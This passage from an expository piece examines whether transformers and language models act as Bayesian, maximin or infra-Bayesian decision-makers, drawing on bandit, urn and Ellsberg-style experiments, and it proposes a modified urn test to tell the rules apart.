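In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) applied two such tests to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers to name the best arm of a bandit from a record of earlier pulls and rewards. In theory, with unlimited data and a large enough network, this training produces Thompson sampling.

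One test swaps a record for another that carries the same evidence. For arms that either pay or don't, only the number of wins and losses on each arm matters, so reordering the record shouldn't change the action probabilities. The other test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect its own beliefs to drift in a particular direction. After seven heads in ten flips, for example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of two thirds. If heads comes up, its estimate will rise to 9/13, and if tails comes up, it will fall to 8/13. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is

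$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}=\tfrac{2}{3},$$

exactly where it started. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. To test it, Chen and colleagues had to build versions of the network that also predict rewards, so that the network could generate its own imagined future.

The networks failed both tests in all three kinds of bandit, even when they earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling. Forcing the networks to ignore order did not remove the violations. Language models fail similar tests. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) notes that reordering a set of examples can change a model's next prediction, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction. It proposes measuring the size of the departure instead of treating any departure as a refutation.

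These failures seem to refute the claim that the networks compute Bayes' rule exactly, but not the claim that their performance is near-Bayesian. They are also not evidence for a worst-case rule, because ordinary approximation error would produce the same failures.

### The variety of training tasks

The number of different tasks in training also affects what a network learns. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) varied this number for networks trained on urns of balls, linear regression and classification. The networks learned two types of predictor. A memorising predictor treats the training tasks as the only possible ones, while a generalising predictor allows for every task the underlying distribution could produce.

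For example, suppose training included only two coins, which land heads 30% and 80% of the time. A new coin lands heads on 50 of 100 flips. The memorising predictor becomes almost certain that this is the 30% coin and gives the next flip a 30% chance of heads. A generalising predictor with a uniform prior gives it a 50% chance. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but realizability fails for the memoriser.

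*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four such ideal predictors as the number of tasks and the length of the sequences change. One memorising predictor does worse as the number of tasks grows, while the other three stay fairly stable. Identifying the task works better when tasks are few and sequences are short, while estimating the sequence's statistics directly works better when tasks are many and sequences are long. More varied training can therefore correct a narrow prior without making the network more cautious.

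The evidence is mixed on whether trained networks follow Bayes' rule outside the range of their training tasks. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work in which capable transformers tracked Bayesian predictors within the function families they had trained on, and within mixtures of those families, but departed from Bayes' rule beyond them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often stayed close to Bayesian answers even when the test data came from a different distribution. How far Bayesian behaviour extends probably depends on the tasks and on how much the new data differ from the training data.

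### Language models and the unknown urn

Language models show one pattern that looks like maximin. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble with known 50/50 odds and an urn with an unknown mixture. Most models chose the known gamble almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. Steering towards sadness made two models, Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, more willing to choose the unknown urn.

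These outputs match a rule on one kind of question, and several explanations fit. The models may have learned the preference from text about Ellsberg's experiment or from general advice to prefer known risks. If the two options offer the same prize, a Bayesian with no view about the colours values them equally, so even a slight habit of breaking ties towards the known gamble would lead it to choose that gamble nearly 100% of the time. If an induced mood can shift the choice, the models are probably not applying a fixed decision rule.

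Raising the prize on the unknown urn would distinguish these explanations. Suppose the known gamble pays 100 dollars. A Bayesian who favours the known gamble only to break ties should switch when the unknown urn offers 101 dollars. A maximin agent whose credal set gives the winning colour a chance between 40% and 60% should switch above 125 dollars. If its set allows any mixture, no prize would make it switch. If a model does act on a credal set, the prize at which it switches would measure the width of that set.

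### A test that would tell the rules apart

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trained network follows the infra-Bayesian rule, including its update. Aryal and colleagues programmed the rule into their agent, so its choices are not evidence of what training would produce.

A small change to Ellsberg's urn game would make a suitable test. The dealer draws a ball from the usual urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If the ball is yellow, the round ends and the network receives either 90 dollars or nothing, depending on the version of the game. Otherwise the dealer announces that the ball isn't yellow, and the network must bet on red or black. Red always pays 90 dollars, while black pays 60 in some rounds and 120 in others. The network knows the version and the prizes from the start and can't randomize its bet.

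| Rule | Black pays $60, yellow pays $90 | Black pays $60, yellow pays nothing | Black pays $120, yellow pays $90 | Black pays $120, yellow pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian that expects 30 black balls | red | red | black | black |
| Minimax regret | red | red | black | black |
| Maximin after conditioning each distribution | red | red | red | red |
| Infra-Bayesian | black | red | black | red |

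Only the infra-Bayesian agent's bet depends on what yellow would have paid. In the rounds where black pays 60 dollars, a plan to bet on black guarantees an average of 40 dollars if yellow pays 90, but zero if yellow pays nothing. A plan to bet on red guarantees an average of 30 dollars either way. For a Bayesian, the payment for yellow cancels out, whatever the prior. The table doesn't separate a Bayesian from an agent that minimises its largest regret, but the anti-coordination game of Galeazzi and Rich, in which those two rules disagreed, could.

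The test needs a control in which the network learns that the urn holds exactly 30 balls of each colour. The infra-Bayesian agent should then bet like the Bayesian. If a network's bet still changed with the payment for yellow, the network would be reacting to an irrelevant number.

Training should use many games of this form with other colours, numbers of balls and prizes. One group of networks would face a dealer who fixes each mixture after inspecting the network's current policy, which favours maximin. Another group would face mixtures drawn from a fixed distribution. Even if the first group reproduced the last row of the table on its training games, its networks might only have learned the best bet for each version separately. New combinations of numbers and prizes would test whether the rule generalises, as would games with two announcements in a row if training had included only one.

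Researchers could use the methods of Tsvilodub and colleagues to test whether a network computes the rule. When yellow pays 90 dollars, the infra-Bayesian update attaches a constant of 60 dollars to the urn with no black balls and zero to the urn with 60 black balls. A decoder could search for these constants in the network's internal state. If researchers then erased them after the announcement, the network should switch from black to red. They would need to run the same decoder on untrained networks, because those also retain much of their input.

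A transformer might pass every behavioural test without containing any such constants. Like the flight model, it could go back over the whole history at each choice and compare complete plans from scratch. Its choices would then follow the infra-Bayesian rule even though it never performed the infra-Bayesian update.
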